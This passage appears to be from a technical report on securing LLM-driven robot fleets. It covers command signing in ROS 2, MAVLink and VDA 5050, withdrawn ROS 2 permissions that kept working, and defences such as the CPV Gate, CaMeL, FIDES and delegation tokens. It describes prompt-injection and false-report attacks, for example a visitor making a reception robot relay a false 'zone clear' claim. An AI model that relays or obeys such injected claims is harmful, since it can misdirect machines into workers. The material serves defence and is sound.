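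The approach works only for claims that a robot can check with its sensors. A truck can check what is in bay 4 this way, but not whether a supervisor approved a handover.

### How far the results apply to real fleets

Huang and colleagues sent the simulated robots' actions through ROS 2, which many real robots also use, but they left tests with larger teams of real robots to future work. They list sensor noise, network delays, positioning errors and interruptions by people among the factors that could change the results. Some of these might disrupt an attack, but poor sensor data could make a robot rely more on what other robots report.

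The simulations also gave the language models a lot of freedom. In the IJCAI paper, the safety rules were text in the prompt, and no separate program checked what the robots did. Navigation software that enforces zone boundaries outside the model would stop most of the patrol violations, regardless of the model's output. It would not stop a false handoff report, because a robot can send one without crossing a boundary.

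All three models in the August study are old. The IJCAI paper includes one test of a newer model, GPT-5.1, on the warehouse patrol. GPT-5.1 scored a perfect 100 for resisting unsafe requests, but its spread score was 0.62, only slightly below the 0.69 for GPT-3.5. This spread score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to indirect spread, so it is not comparable with the August study's. Neither study covers the several models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.1. Better resistance to prompt injection may help less here than it does with web pages or signs, because a robot can ignore every instruction on a poster but has to use other robots' reports to do its job.

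Old models may also stay in use for a long time. Huang and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because earlier researchers had attacked a Go2 that used it, and chose Qwen3 after Unitree's technical staff told them that Go2-Air robots sold in China use models from that family.

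## Signed and authorised commands: ROS 2, MAVLink and warehouse fleets

Signatures are much better at stopping outsiders than at stopping robots that belong to the team. If Ghost Robotics' patrol robot had required a valid signature on every command, a computer posing as its control tablet could not have steered it. Signatures would not have stopped the false reports in the patrol and hospital simulations, because the robots that sent them were genuine team members. The software for ROS 2 robots and many drones includes suitable protection, but it is off by default. VDA 5050, a German specification for mixed warehouse fleets, leaves this protection to whoever sets up the network.

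### How a signed command works

Suppose the fleet manager orders truck 7 to drive to bay 4. A fully protected order involves six steps.

1. Before any orders go out, the fleet manager generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and shares the public one. Truck 7 receives the public key in a certificate, in which an authority that the truck already trusts confirms whose key it is.
2. The fleet manager writes a message *m* containing its own name, the recipient's name, the command, the time *t* and a counter *n* that goes up with each order.
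3. Its software condenses *m* into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature *s*. Changing one character of *m* would change the hash.
4. Truck 7 uses the public key to verify that *s* matches *m*, and checks that *m* names truck 7 as the recipient.
5. The truck compares *n* with the last counter it accepted from this sender, and *t* with its own clock.
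6. It looks up whether the fleet manager may give this command to this truck.

If *P* is the list of permitted combinations and Δ is the longest delay the truck tolerates, the last two steps amount to:

*n* > *n*(last), *t*(now) − *t* ≤ Δ, and (sender, command, recipient) ∈ *P*

The counter and the time stamp overlap, but each catches some orders that the other misses. A counter lets the truck reject a second copy of an order, even one that arrives a moment after the first. It does not catch an order that someone held back and delivered an hour late, because the truck has never received that number. The time stamp catches the late order, but only if both clocks are roughly right.

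The table takes the same order through six failures.

| Failure | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown sender | A visitor's laptop sends the order | Signature: no trusted authority has certified the laptop's key |
| Wrong recipient | Truck 7 receives a genuine order meant for truck 3 | Recipient's name in the signed message |
| Altered content | Bay 4 becomes bay 14 on the way | Signature: it no longer matches the message |
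| Replay | Yesterday's order arrives again | Counter or time stamp |
| Forbidden action | A cleaning robot with a valid certificate sends the order | Permission list |
| Stolen key | An intruder signs a new order with the fleet manager's private key | None |

SharkNinja got the fifth row wrong, since its broker verified the sender but then applied too broad a permission. In the sixth row, the intruder has all the fleet manager's permissions and can fill in the right recipient, a fresh counter and the current time.

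Operators can limit the damage from a stolen key even if they can't tell from a message that its key was stolen. A security chip prevents copying by signing messages without releasing the key, although an intruder who controls the computer can still use the chip to sign messages. Certificates that expire after a few days limit how long a stolen key is useful. Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with it, for example to starting a cleaning cycle rather than sending any truck anywhere.

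Some systems, including MAVLink, use a single secret key shared by both ends instead of a private and a public key. This is faster and makes the signature shorter, but anyone who can check a signature can also create one.

### What ROS 2 checks

ROS 2 relies on separate software, called middleware, to deliver messages. The default is the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard that came out of aerospace and defence (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware*). An extension called DDS Security adds authentication, access control and encryption. A set of ROS 2 tools called SROS2 creates the keys and files it needs.

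According to the ROS 2 documentation, each protected unit, called an enclave, needs six files. Three establish its identity: the certificate of the authority that signs every enclave's certificate, the enclave's own certificate, and its private key. The other three cover permissions: the certificate of the authority that grants them, a signed governance file with rules for the whole network, and a signed file listing what the enclave may do.

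When truck 7's navigation program starts, it and the fleet manager exchange certificates, and each checks that the identity authority signed the other's. They also check the signatures on the permission files, which list the topics each may publish to and read. If the fleet manager's file allows it to publish to truck 7's destination topic, the order can go through. The two then encrypt their messages with AES-GCM, a widely used method that also detects alterations.

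These permissions apply to topics, not to message contents. The file can allow or forbid the fleet manager to publish destinations for truck 7, but it cannot allow bay 4 and forbid the cold store. To restrict individual destinations, an operator needs another program to check each one.

The operator also decides how much one identity covers. A ROS 2 design document allows an enclave for each process, user or robot, or a single one for a whole swarm. A shared identity is easier to administer, but a valid certificate then shows only that something in the swarm sent the message. The two authorities let one department issue identities and another grant permissions, but the documentation notes that operators often use one certificate for both. Anyone who stole its private key could create an identity for a new robot and grant it any permission.

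All of this is off by default, and installing the six files has no effect until the operator also turns on a master switch. Even then, a program with missing or faulty files starts without security unless the operator has chosen strict enforcement. Two programs with the same mistake could presumably exchange unprotected messages while everyone believed the fleet was secure. The permissive setting is useful during development, when a typing error would otherwise stop the robot from starting, but it is a poor choice for a working warehouse.

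Since a 2025 release, ROS 2 has given its highest level of support to Zenoh, an alternative to DDS designed for unreliable wireless networks. Zenoh systems commonly pass messages through a router, which gives an operator who switches from DDS one more machine to protect. ROS 2's *Setting up security* explains that the router needs its own keys and certificates.

### Withdrawn permissions that still worked

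ROS 2 was not fully secure even with all its security features turned on correctly. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, assumed a fleet with perfect settings and one compromised robot. They built a formal model of how ROS 2 handles messages and found four weaknesses using a model checker, a program that searches a model for states that break a given rule. This method can find flaws but cannot rule out others.

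Two of the weaknesses leaked information. A default setting left certain messages signed but unencrypted, revealing which robots were exchanging what kind of data. Permission files in official example projects also listed other robots' permissions.

The other two let a robot send commands after the operator had withdrawn its permission. SROS2 did not revoke an old permission file when the operator issued a new one, and the old file's signature remained valid. A running program also kept its old permissions until it restarted, and the operator could not force a compromised robot to restart the program. The first fault is a kind of replay in which the robot reuses an outdated permission instead of an outdated command. A time stamp on the truck's orders would not help, because the orders are new.

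Deng and colleagues tested the consequences on simulated fleets from Open-RMF, an open-source framework for coordinating mixed fleets. Open-RMF is built on ROS 2 and relies on its security features for messages between robots, so it inherited the weaknesses. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept its access to doors in areas it had already finished, and closed them on other robots. On a simulated campus, one robot reported false positions in another's name, and the planner sent the second robot into an obstacle.

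They also tested three small wheeled TurtleBot 3 robots in a warehouse task designed by Amazon's robotics group. With its own obstacle avoidance off, the misdirected robot hit walls and other robots. With obstacle avoidance on, it avoided collisions but stopped working because the planner's commands conflicted with what its sensors detected. No security check had caught the false report.

Part of the problem was that ROS 2 messages did not identify their publisher to the receiving program. The middleware had checked that the sender belonged to the network, but the planner could not determine which robot was reporting a position. SROS2 also kept no log, so tracing the source afterwards would have been difficult.

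Open Robotics, which maintained ROS 2, acknowledged the findings and added instructions to the test version for revoking certificates by hand. Deng and colleagues noted that there was still no complete, automatic solution. They built their own defence, which encrypts each message so that only the intended receivers can read it, and reported that the slowdown was acceptable. Their main tests used Foxy, a ROS 2 version from 2020. Operators of newer versions should test whether a withdrawn permission stops working, since the original design required a manual step that is easy to forget.

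### MAVLink and the shared key

*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) describes MAVLink as the command protocol used by the two leading open-source drone autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. Its first version had no authentication, so any transmitter on the right frequency could send commands. The second version added optional signing.

MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies 13 extra bytes for each signed message. One byte identifies the communication link, six hold a time stamp and six hold the signature:

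signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link ID + time stamp)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the plus signs mean that the software joins the items end to end. The sender and receiver both hold the 32-byte key. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Six bytes is short for a signature, but it allows 2⁴⁸ values, about 281 trillion. An attacker who could only guess, at 1,000 attempts a second, would need nearly 9,000 years on average.

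The time stamp counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015 and must rise with every message. A drone rejects a signed message if its time stamp is lower than that of the last message from the same sender and link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. Suppose the clock reads 12:00:00 and the last accepted command was stamped 11:59:58. A copy of a command from 11:59:50 fails the first test, and one from yesterday fails both. If the drone has no earlier message from a sender, only the one-minute limit applies.

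If a ground station and ten drones share a signing key, a valid signature shows only that one of the eleven sent the message. Any drone could sign an order in the ground station's name, and an intruder who extracted the key from one crashed drone could command the other nine. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* treats a network-wide key as a requirement, but the specification allows separate keys. Its standard code libraries support one key per link, but a developer may store several and use a different one for each connection. If the ground station used a different key for each drone, an intruder could not use the key from a crashed drone to command the others.

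MAVLink signing also has no permission list. A device with the key can send any signed command, so a sensor that only needs to report the weather has the same authority as the pilot. Of the pallet truck's six failures, signing therefore doesn't catch the forbidden action, in addition to the stolen key.

### Signing on a real autopilot

PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* describes how one autopilot applies the specification. Signing is off by default, and turning it on has no effect until the owner also installs a key. PX4 accepts the key only over a USB cable, so a remote attacker can't replace it. The autopilot stores the key on a memory card, so anyone with physical access to the drone can read the key or disable signing by removing the card.

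PX4 always accepts three kinds of message without a signature: radio status, the positions of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings. Some of the equipment that sends them cannot sign messages. The exception keeps PX4 from ignoring a real warning, but an outsider could, in principle, send a false one.

The specification's rule against replay is sound, but it can also fail in practice because of how people turn off their drones. PX4 saves the current timestamp during an orderly shutdown, but most people just pull out the battery. On the next start, the stored timestamp usually goes back to when the owner installed the key, which could be months earlier.

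The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists unauthenticated MAVLink access as CVE-2026-1579, published on 31 March 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) explains that without signing, anyone who can reach the interface can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone, and rates the severity 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) links to PX4's guides on signing and secure settings. Signing was already available when the entry appeared, but owners had to turn it on.

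There is experimental evidence that MAVLink signing works. Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, simulated a 5G phone network carrying commands to a drone and assumed that an attacker controlled one base station. The attacker altered navigation commands while the operator's connection looked normal. Encrypting the link from the base station to the rest of the network did not help, because the attacker altered the commands before that encryption began. With MAVLink signing on, the drone rejected the altered commands.

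Signing also made the system depend on accurate clocks. When the researchers set the ground station's clock back to 2020, the drone rejected genuine commands. The same fault in a central fleet manager could stop every robot it controls, so a fleet with signed commands needs a reliable time source and a way to stop robots that works even when the clocks are wrong. Sonaglio and colleagues used scripts in place of a full autopilot and did not transmit over the air, so their delay measurements are less certain than their finding that signing blocked the alterations.

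### VDA 5050 and the message broker

The pallet order most closely resembles traffic under VDA 5050, a voluntary specification for connecting robots of different makes to one fleet controller. The German car industry association, VDA, publishes it and developed it with the machinery makers' association, VDMA. In version 3.0.0, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), an order lists points and the stretches of route between them. The order is sent as JSON, a plain-text data format, over MQTT, a protocol that uses a central message broker, as SharkNinja's cloud did.

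The VDA 5050 specification lists cybersecurity among the topics it does not cover, and later leaves protocol security to the broker's configuration. The MQTT standard's security chapter, as copied in Solace's *Security*, makes the implementer responsible for authentication, authorisation and integrity. Because both documents leave every check to whoever installs the system, a fleet can comply fully with VDA 5050 and still obey commands from any computer on the network.

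The design also gives the truck little basis for refusing a bad order. Fleet control holds the full route map, including restrictions on which robots may use which routes. It sends each truck only the routes that truck may use, not the restrictions. If an impostor sends truck 7 down a forbidden aisle, the truck has no rule to check the order against. VDA 5050 includes optional zones, but these also come from fleet control, so an impostor could presumably send false ones.

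Disconnecting an impostor would not immediately cancel an order either. A truck that loses contact with the broker keeps its order and continues to the last point fleet control has released. This is sensible in a building with patchy Wi-Fi, but staff need a separate way to stop the trucks.

An installer can use the broker to limit what each machine reads and publishes. VDA suggests including each robot's maker and serial number in its topic names, which makes these permissions easy to write. Truck 7 needs to read only its own orders and publish only its own reports, and only fleet control needs to publish orders. If each machine had its own certificate, these rules would stop a cleaning robot from commanding a truck. VDA does not make the naming scheme compulsory because cloud providers have their own, so an installer may have to rewrite the rules when a warehouse changes provider.

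The truck still relies on the broker to pass on commands unaltered. Installers usually protect the connections with TLS, the encryption that websites use, but TLS protects the connection from fleet control to the broker separately from the one between the broker and the truck, so the broker can read and alter the message. Beckhoff's *Security*, the automation company's guide to sending its own control messages over MQTT, warns that TLS does not secure the devices against one another. The OPC Foundation, which sets standards for industrial communication, makes a similar point and says that some applications may need end-to-end protection.

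The OPC Foundation's method for doing that uses a binary format, and its JSON messages rely on the broker for security. VDA 5050 requires JSON. VDA 5050 messages can hold extra fields, so two makers could agree to add a signature that the truck checks itself. But every maker in the warehouse would have to choose the same signature scheme, and version 3.0.0 does not provide one.

### The cost in speed

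Engineers have long cited delay as a reason for leaving security off. In *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, a 2018 study of wired and wireless networks, SROS2 nearly doubled the delay on a wired network in some cases. A VPN performed better than SROS2 in most of the tests.

Message size also affects how much security slows communication. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured DDS Security on medical data. With security on, small messages took longer on a wired link because encryption and checking add a fixed overhead to each one. When the system sent messages in batches, throughput was nearly the same with and without security. For MAVLink, Sonaglio and colleagues ran three five-minute tests with signing and three without, and commands took about 19 to 20 milliseconds either way.

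Whether the delay matters depends on the command. If an unprotected order reached a truck in 2 milliseconds, nobody in the warehouse would notice if that doubled to 4. But a four-legged robot adjusts its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, according to Sabouri's *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), so a cycle may last only a millisecond. Those signals normally stay inside the robot, so a designer could protect everything that crosses the wireless network and treat the internal balancing loop separately, provided outsiders cannot reach it. The delay is therefore a weak argument against signing the orders that fleets exchange.

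### How many operators turn it on

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of robot fleets that use these features. According to Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report*, the project does not track its users and relies on totals such as downloads. Download counts don't show whether an operator later turned on a security feature.

The available evidence suggests that many operators do not use MAVLink signing. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes it as "optional and often disabled" but gives no figure. Sonaglio and colleagues say that some operators leave it off to make drones and ground stations easier to connect.

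*Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) found more than 100 publicly reachable systems running the first version of ROS, which accepted connections from any program. Some were simulators and others appeared to be real robots. The researchers took over one with its owner's consent, and found two of their own robots that they had not meant to expose. Sabouri cites a later count of 643 DDS services on the public internet. Neither count gives the proportion of robots without protection, because DDS has many uses outside robotics and most robots sit behind firewalls that scans can't get through. The 2018 scan does show that even specialists can expose a robot by accident, which is an argument for having security on by default.

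### Keys for robots from different makers

The best practical objection to these measures is the work of managing keys. A company's warehouse may have trucks from one supplier, cleaning robots from another and drones from a third, each with its own set-up tools. Staff have to install keys, revoke them when the company sells a robot or sends it for repair, and renew certificates before they expire so that machines don't stop.

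Part of this objection applies only to shared keys. If each of *N* machines shares a separate secret with every other, the warehouse has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 keys to manage, or 1,225 for 50 machines. With certificates, each machine needs one key pair and one certificate, so 50 machines need 50 certificates and one authority they all trust. Adding a robot requires one more certificate and no changes to the existing robots.

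Industrial suppliers already offer ways to automate this. MindSphere's *Connecting to OPC UA PubSub Service via MQTT* describes a cloud service to which the operator uploads its own authority's certificate once. The service then admits any device whose certificate comes from that authority or from one it has approved. HiveMQ's *Reference Architecture for VDA5050* proposes securing the broker and its clients and connecting them to the company's central authentication system. HiveMQ sells brokers, so it has an interest in a design built around one, but using an existing staff login system is reasonable.

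Robot makers can also manage a separate key for each robot. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged robot whose units each have their own cryptographic key, with Unitree's robots, where researchers found credentials that worked across a fleet. Unitree's approach cost less to run, but that advantage ended when someone published the key.

These proposals make it practical to prove each machine's identity, provided its maker lets the operator install certificates. VDA 5050 does not require makers to allow this, and adding a common installation procedure to the standard would probably save more work than any new cryptography. Someone must still decide which machines may command which others, and update that list as jobs change. A small warehouse with four trucks may reasonably settle for a well-configured broker, with a separate certificate for each truck and strict topic permissions.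 Signatures that the trucks check themselves are more useful when several companies share the broker or it runs in someone else's cloud.

### What European law and ISO 10218 require

Two European laws will require some of this, though neither prescribes a particular type of signature. As of December 2026, their main design rules do not yet apply.

The Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not create a hazardous situation. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in that software. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could lead to a hazard. It would be hard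 to argue that a warehouse truck meets these requirements if anyone on the Wi-Fi could drive it into a worker.

The Cyber Resilience Act (EU 2024/2847) covers most products with software and a data connection, but exempts those made exclusively for defence or national security. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty also applies to products already on the market. From 11 December 2027, makers will also have to design products, based on a risk assessment, to prevent unauthorised access, for example through authentication, and to protect commands against unauthorised changes.

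The act also requires secure default settings, with an exception for tailor-made products if the business customer agrees. This requirement may have the greatest effect on robots, because ROS 2 and PX4 both leave their protection off by default. A company that sells a finished robot will be responsible for its settings and will find it harder to blame the defaults of the open-source software inside.

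ISO 10218 is a safety standard for industrial robots such as factory arms. Its latest edition, published in two parts in February 2025, added cybersecurity requirements for cases where a security failure could affect safety. It has no date of legal force because ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. It does not cover the pallet truck, because driverless trucks come under ISO 3691-4. VDA 5050 takes its definition of a mobile robot from ISO 3691-4.

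### When the sender is mistaken

A system can pass every check in this section and still carry out a harmful command. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) gives the example of SMACCMPilot, a drone autopilot from a US military research project on hacking-resistant software. SMACCMPilot authenticated every command and rejected any that broke the protocol's format, but a well-formed command that the protocol allowed could still have harmed the drone.

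In a fleet, an uncompromised machine may send such a command. If a misleading sign causes an inspection robot to report that bay 4 is clear, the report and the fleet manager's resulting order will both carry valid signatures, but neither signature is evidence that the bay is clear.

If the warehouse keeps the signed messages, investigators can trace the order to the fleet manager and the false report to the inspection robot. They could not do this if the whole fleet shared one key. But to stop the truck before it moves, the fleet manager must check the report against other evidence, such as a recent reading from a second sensor in the bay.

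## Tracking where a claim came from: the provenance gate and related designs

A fleet manager that receives a signed report that zone B is clear still has to find out whether the report is true. Huang and colleagues, who ran the patrol and hospital simulations, built a program that does part of this job. Their Claim Provenance and Verification (CPV) Gate examines each message before another robot or a central planner can rely on it, and looks for evidence that supports the claim. The evidence can be a local inspection or a record that the central planner has already verified. The gate then gives the claim one of four labels:

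- "Verified" means that the gate found supporting evidence.
- "Contradictory" means that the claim conflicts with other records.
- "Requires local check" means that the receiving robot should look for itself first.
- "Unverified" means that the gate found nothing to support the claim.

### One claim, with and without the gate

Suppose a visitor targets truck 7 with the reception-robot attack from the patrol and hospital section. The truck rejects orders to enter zone B while people are working there, so the visitor tells the reception robot that the zone is clear. Without the gate, the robot repeats this in its next status message but doesn't mention the visitor, and truck 7's planner sends the truck in.

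With the gate on, the reception robot still sends the same report. Before the message reaches truck 7's planner, the gate classifies it as a claim that a zone is clear, looks for an inspection of zone B and finds none. It labels the claim unverified and adds a warning that the message is not conclusive evidence that the zone is clear. The planner can then keep the truck out, ask for an inspection, or ignore the warning and send the truck in.

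Huang and colleagues tested the gate in a mode that blocks nothing. Verified messages go through unchanged, and all others go through with a warning that the planner can ignore. In teams where a central planner stays in charge, the gate adds its warnings to the feedback robots send to that planner.

### How much the gate helped

The test used one language model, Qwen3, with safety rules in its prompts. Huang and colleagues chose one task for each of the three ways of organising a team and ran each condition three times. The table shows the violation rate and the number of forbidden actions the robots carried out.

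| Task and design | Attacker | Rate without gate | Rate with gate | Actions without gate | Actions with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse patrol, DMAS | Outsider | 93.3% | 44.4% | 16 | 8 |
| Warehouse patrol, DMAS | Insider | 100% | 55.6% | 15 | 10 |
| Air and ground patrol, HMAS-1 | Outsider | 87.5% | 37.5% | 21 | 9 |
| Air and ground patrol, HMAS-1 | Insider | 66.7% | 54.2% | 16 | 13 |
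| Item handoff, HMAS-2 | Outsider | 33.3% | 11.1% | 6 | 2 |
| Item handoff, HMAS-2 | Insider | 38.9% | 16.7% | 7 | 3 |

The abstract of the study reports that the gate cut the violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%. These are plain averages of the six rates in each column:

(93.3 + 100 + 87.5 + 66.7 + 33.3 + 38.9) / 6 = 70.0

(44.4 + 55.6 + 37.5 + 54.2 + 11.1 + 16.7) / 6 = 36.6

The number of forbidden actions fell 44%, from 81 to 45. This total is easier to interpret than the rates, because Huang and colleagues do not state the rates' denominators. On the warehouse patrol, for example, an insider has five possible victims, so three runs allow 15 forbidden actions. With the gate on, the robots carried out 10 of these, or 67%, but the reported rate is 55.6%.

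The gate helped least against the insider on the HMAS-1 patrol, where forbidden actions fell only from 16 to 13. That drop may be due to chance. In the study's main experiment, the same model faced the same attack without the gate in five runs, and its robots averaged 3.6 forbidden actions per run, fewer than the 4.3 they averaged with the gate. The outsider's drop on the same patrol, from 21 to 9, is much harder to attribute to chance.

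In some tests, robots mentioned the false claim more often with the gate on. In the insider's attack on the warehouse patrol, the share of cases where the claim reappeared later rose from 0% without the gate to 38.9% with it, while forbidden actions fell. Huang and colleagues explain that a robot may repeat a message's claim that a zone is clear while noting that nobody has verified it. An operator who searched the logs for the false claim could wrongly conclude that the gate had made things worse.

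The gate made 610 decisions across the six conditions. It verified 92 claims (15%), found 18 contradictory (3%), and labelled the other 500 unverified or in need of a local check. If it had blocked every message it could not verify, the teams would have lost 85% of their messages. Many of those messages came from the attacks, so the share would probably be lower in normal operation. But Huang and colleagues report no runs with the gate on and no attacker, and they do not report how much delay the gate adds, so its effect on normal work is unknown.

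### CaMeL and FIDES

A program outside the language model can enforce a rule even when the model would ignore a warning. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for office software, where an assistant reads emails and web pages that may contain injected instructions.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one such design, CaMeL. One language model receives only the user's order and writes a plan. A second model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. A separate program runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call. If an injected email would change a document's recipient, the policy check can stop the document from going out.

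Papers differ on how much this protection reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks, with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss from CaMeL and similar designs at up to 30% of tasks. It also explains that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools report back. This would seriously limit a pallet truck, which may have to choose another route when it finds an aisle blocked. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans use a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

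FIDES, a Microsoft design, gives the planner more freedom. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a label to every piece of data, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything that a model writes takes the least trusted label among its inputs:

T + T → T, T + U → U, U + U → U

FIDES hides untrusted text in a variable, so the planner receives the variable's name but not its contents. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, for example to forward an email without reading it. If it opens the variable, all its later decisions count as untrusted, and the policy may block actions such as sending money.

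Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, an ordinary planner allowed 152 successful injections and FIDES allowed 21. With the checks, neither planner allowed any, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The table shows how many tasks each planner completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
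|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks provided the security, and hiding the text let the planner complete more tasks under those checks, except for travel tasks. FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than a planner with no protection. Better models reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. FIDES also makes extra model calls, which add a delay that Costa and colleagues did not try to minimise.

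Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected planners. An unprotected assistant that can send money or delete files normally has to ask a person first, but the tests let it act without asking. With basic label tracking, the assistant needed approval only when an action broke the policy, which cut approval requests on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion.

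Their own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planner which policies apply. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. For example, a user who endorses an email containing ten errands gives one approval instead of ten. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut requests for approval by a factor of up to 1.9. A warehouse supervisor could endorse one inspection report and release ten trucks, but a mistaken endorsement would misdirect all ten.

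### Why a false report needs only one word

None of these tests involved a robot, and moving the designs to a fleet would expose a gap. Suppose truck 7 used FIDES and received the reception robot's message as untrusted text. Its planner would need information from the message to decide whether to enter zone B. In FIDES, an isolated model can process the hidden text and answer a question about it with only "yes" or "no". Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept such an answer even for important actions, because a single word is unlikely to carry an injected instruction.

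However, the visitor in the example can get the planner to treat zone B as clear just by answering "yes", without injecting an instruction. A stricter policy could prevent untrusted answers from affecting the truck's movement, but then the truck would have to wait for a person or a trusted sensor whenever its only information came from an untrusted message.

The labels could still be useful at the entry robot. If the reception robot's software labelled everything it wrote after talking to a visitor as untrusted, its status message could not pass for a teammate's own observation. The label would record the visitor's involvement even when the message didn't mention the visitor. But a reception robot talks to visitors all day, so nearly all its messages would carry the label. An insider who controls a robot's software could also change the label to "trusted".

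### Credentials for delegated work

FIDES tracks the data behind a decision, while delegation credentials track the authority behind a command. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a digital token that gains a signed entry each time one software agent hands a task to another. In a warehouse, it could work like this:

1. The supervisor signs the first entry, which lets the fleet manager move pallets in zones A and B until 5 pm.
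2. The fleet manager adds an entry that lets truck 7 move pallets in zone B only.
3. Truck 7 asks a door controller to open the door to zone B. The controller checks every signature and confirms that no entry grants more than the one before it.

If the fleet manager had added the cold store to truck 7's entry, the check would have failed, because the supervisor never granted access to the cold store. The first entry also limits how many times agents can pass the task on.

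In a test with several software agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tokens added only 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes. The system rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which fell into six categories. Prakash compares it with the many services that check nothing. A scan by the security company Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers that give AI agents access to tools.

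The last agent can add an entry recording the task's result. For an inspection of zone B, the entry would show which robot reported the zone clear and under whose authority, but not whether the zone was actually clear, since the agent that did the work writes the entry.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a similar chain in which the receiver also checks at every link whether anyone has withdrawn the permission, and never relies on an earlier check. This is the right response to the weakness Deng and colleagues found in ROS 2, where a robot could keep using a permission after the operator had withdrawn it. However, the check requires up-to-date information about withdrawals.

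*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) limits how long and how often one agent can contact another. A central service called the Provider stores each user's rules about who may contact their agents. If the rules allow the contact, the Provider releases a one-time key, which the receiving agent uses to issue a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The agents then communicate directly. If a cleaning robot held a token for ten requests, an intruder who took over the robot could send truck 7 at most ten messages before needing a new token. This helps against attacks that rely on many attempts, but one believable false report may be enough.

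Syros and colleagues tested SAGA on scheduling meetings, filing expense reports and writing documents together, and report that it added minimal overhead and did not affect the tasks. Their design assumes that every agent has a public internet address, which warehouse robots usually lack, for good reason. It also depends on the Provider, and *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) notes that an agent must go back to the Provider whenever its token expires. Short-lived tokens therefore limit the damage from a compromised robot, but a fleet using them would soon stop communicating if the Provider went down.

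### Signed cards and the attempt to check their contents

In Agent2Agent, a protocol Google released in 2025, an agent chooses which other agent to delegate a task to by reading agent cards, public files in which agents describe their skills. Developers can sign these cards, but the protocol does not require it. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about an agent's abilities, or text meant to influence the language model that reads it.

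They searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people reviewed each one and together judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction to recommend the company's own product first. The researchers then had nine language models judge the same cards. The table shows three of the results.

| Model | Suspicious or malicious cards caught | Harmless cards wrongly flagged |
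|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% |

Because most cards were harmless, even a low error rate produced many false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 bad cards but also flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. A fleet in which nearly all reports are true would have the same problem.

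The human reviewers and the models judged only the wording of the cards, not whether the agents could do what they advertised. Judging wording might catch a boastful or manipulative message, but checking a claim like "zone B is clear" requires evidence about the zone, because the wording is the same whether the claim is true or false.

### Checks on what the robot is about to do

Another approach is to check the robot's plan instead of the messages. Huang and colleagues mention three programs that do this. SafePlan checks orders and plans using formal logic, RoboSafe can block or change dangerous actions while the robot is working, and RoboGuard applies safety rules that depend on the robot's surroundings.

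RoboGuard works in two stages. First, a protected language model uses general rules and a description of the robot's environment to produce precise constraints. For example, if the rule is "do not enter areas where people are working" and a map shows people in zone B, the model would produce the constraint that the robot must never enter zone B. The model writes the constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. Second, an ordinary program compares the plan with the constraints. If they conflict, the program changes the plan to satisfy the constraints while staying as close as possible to what the user wanted.

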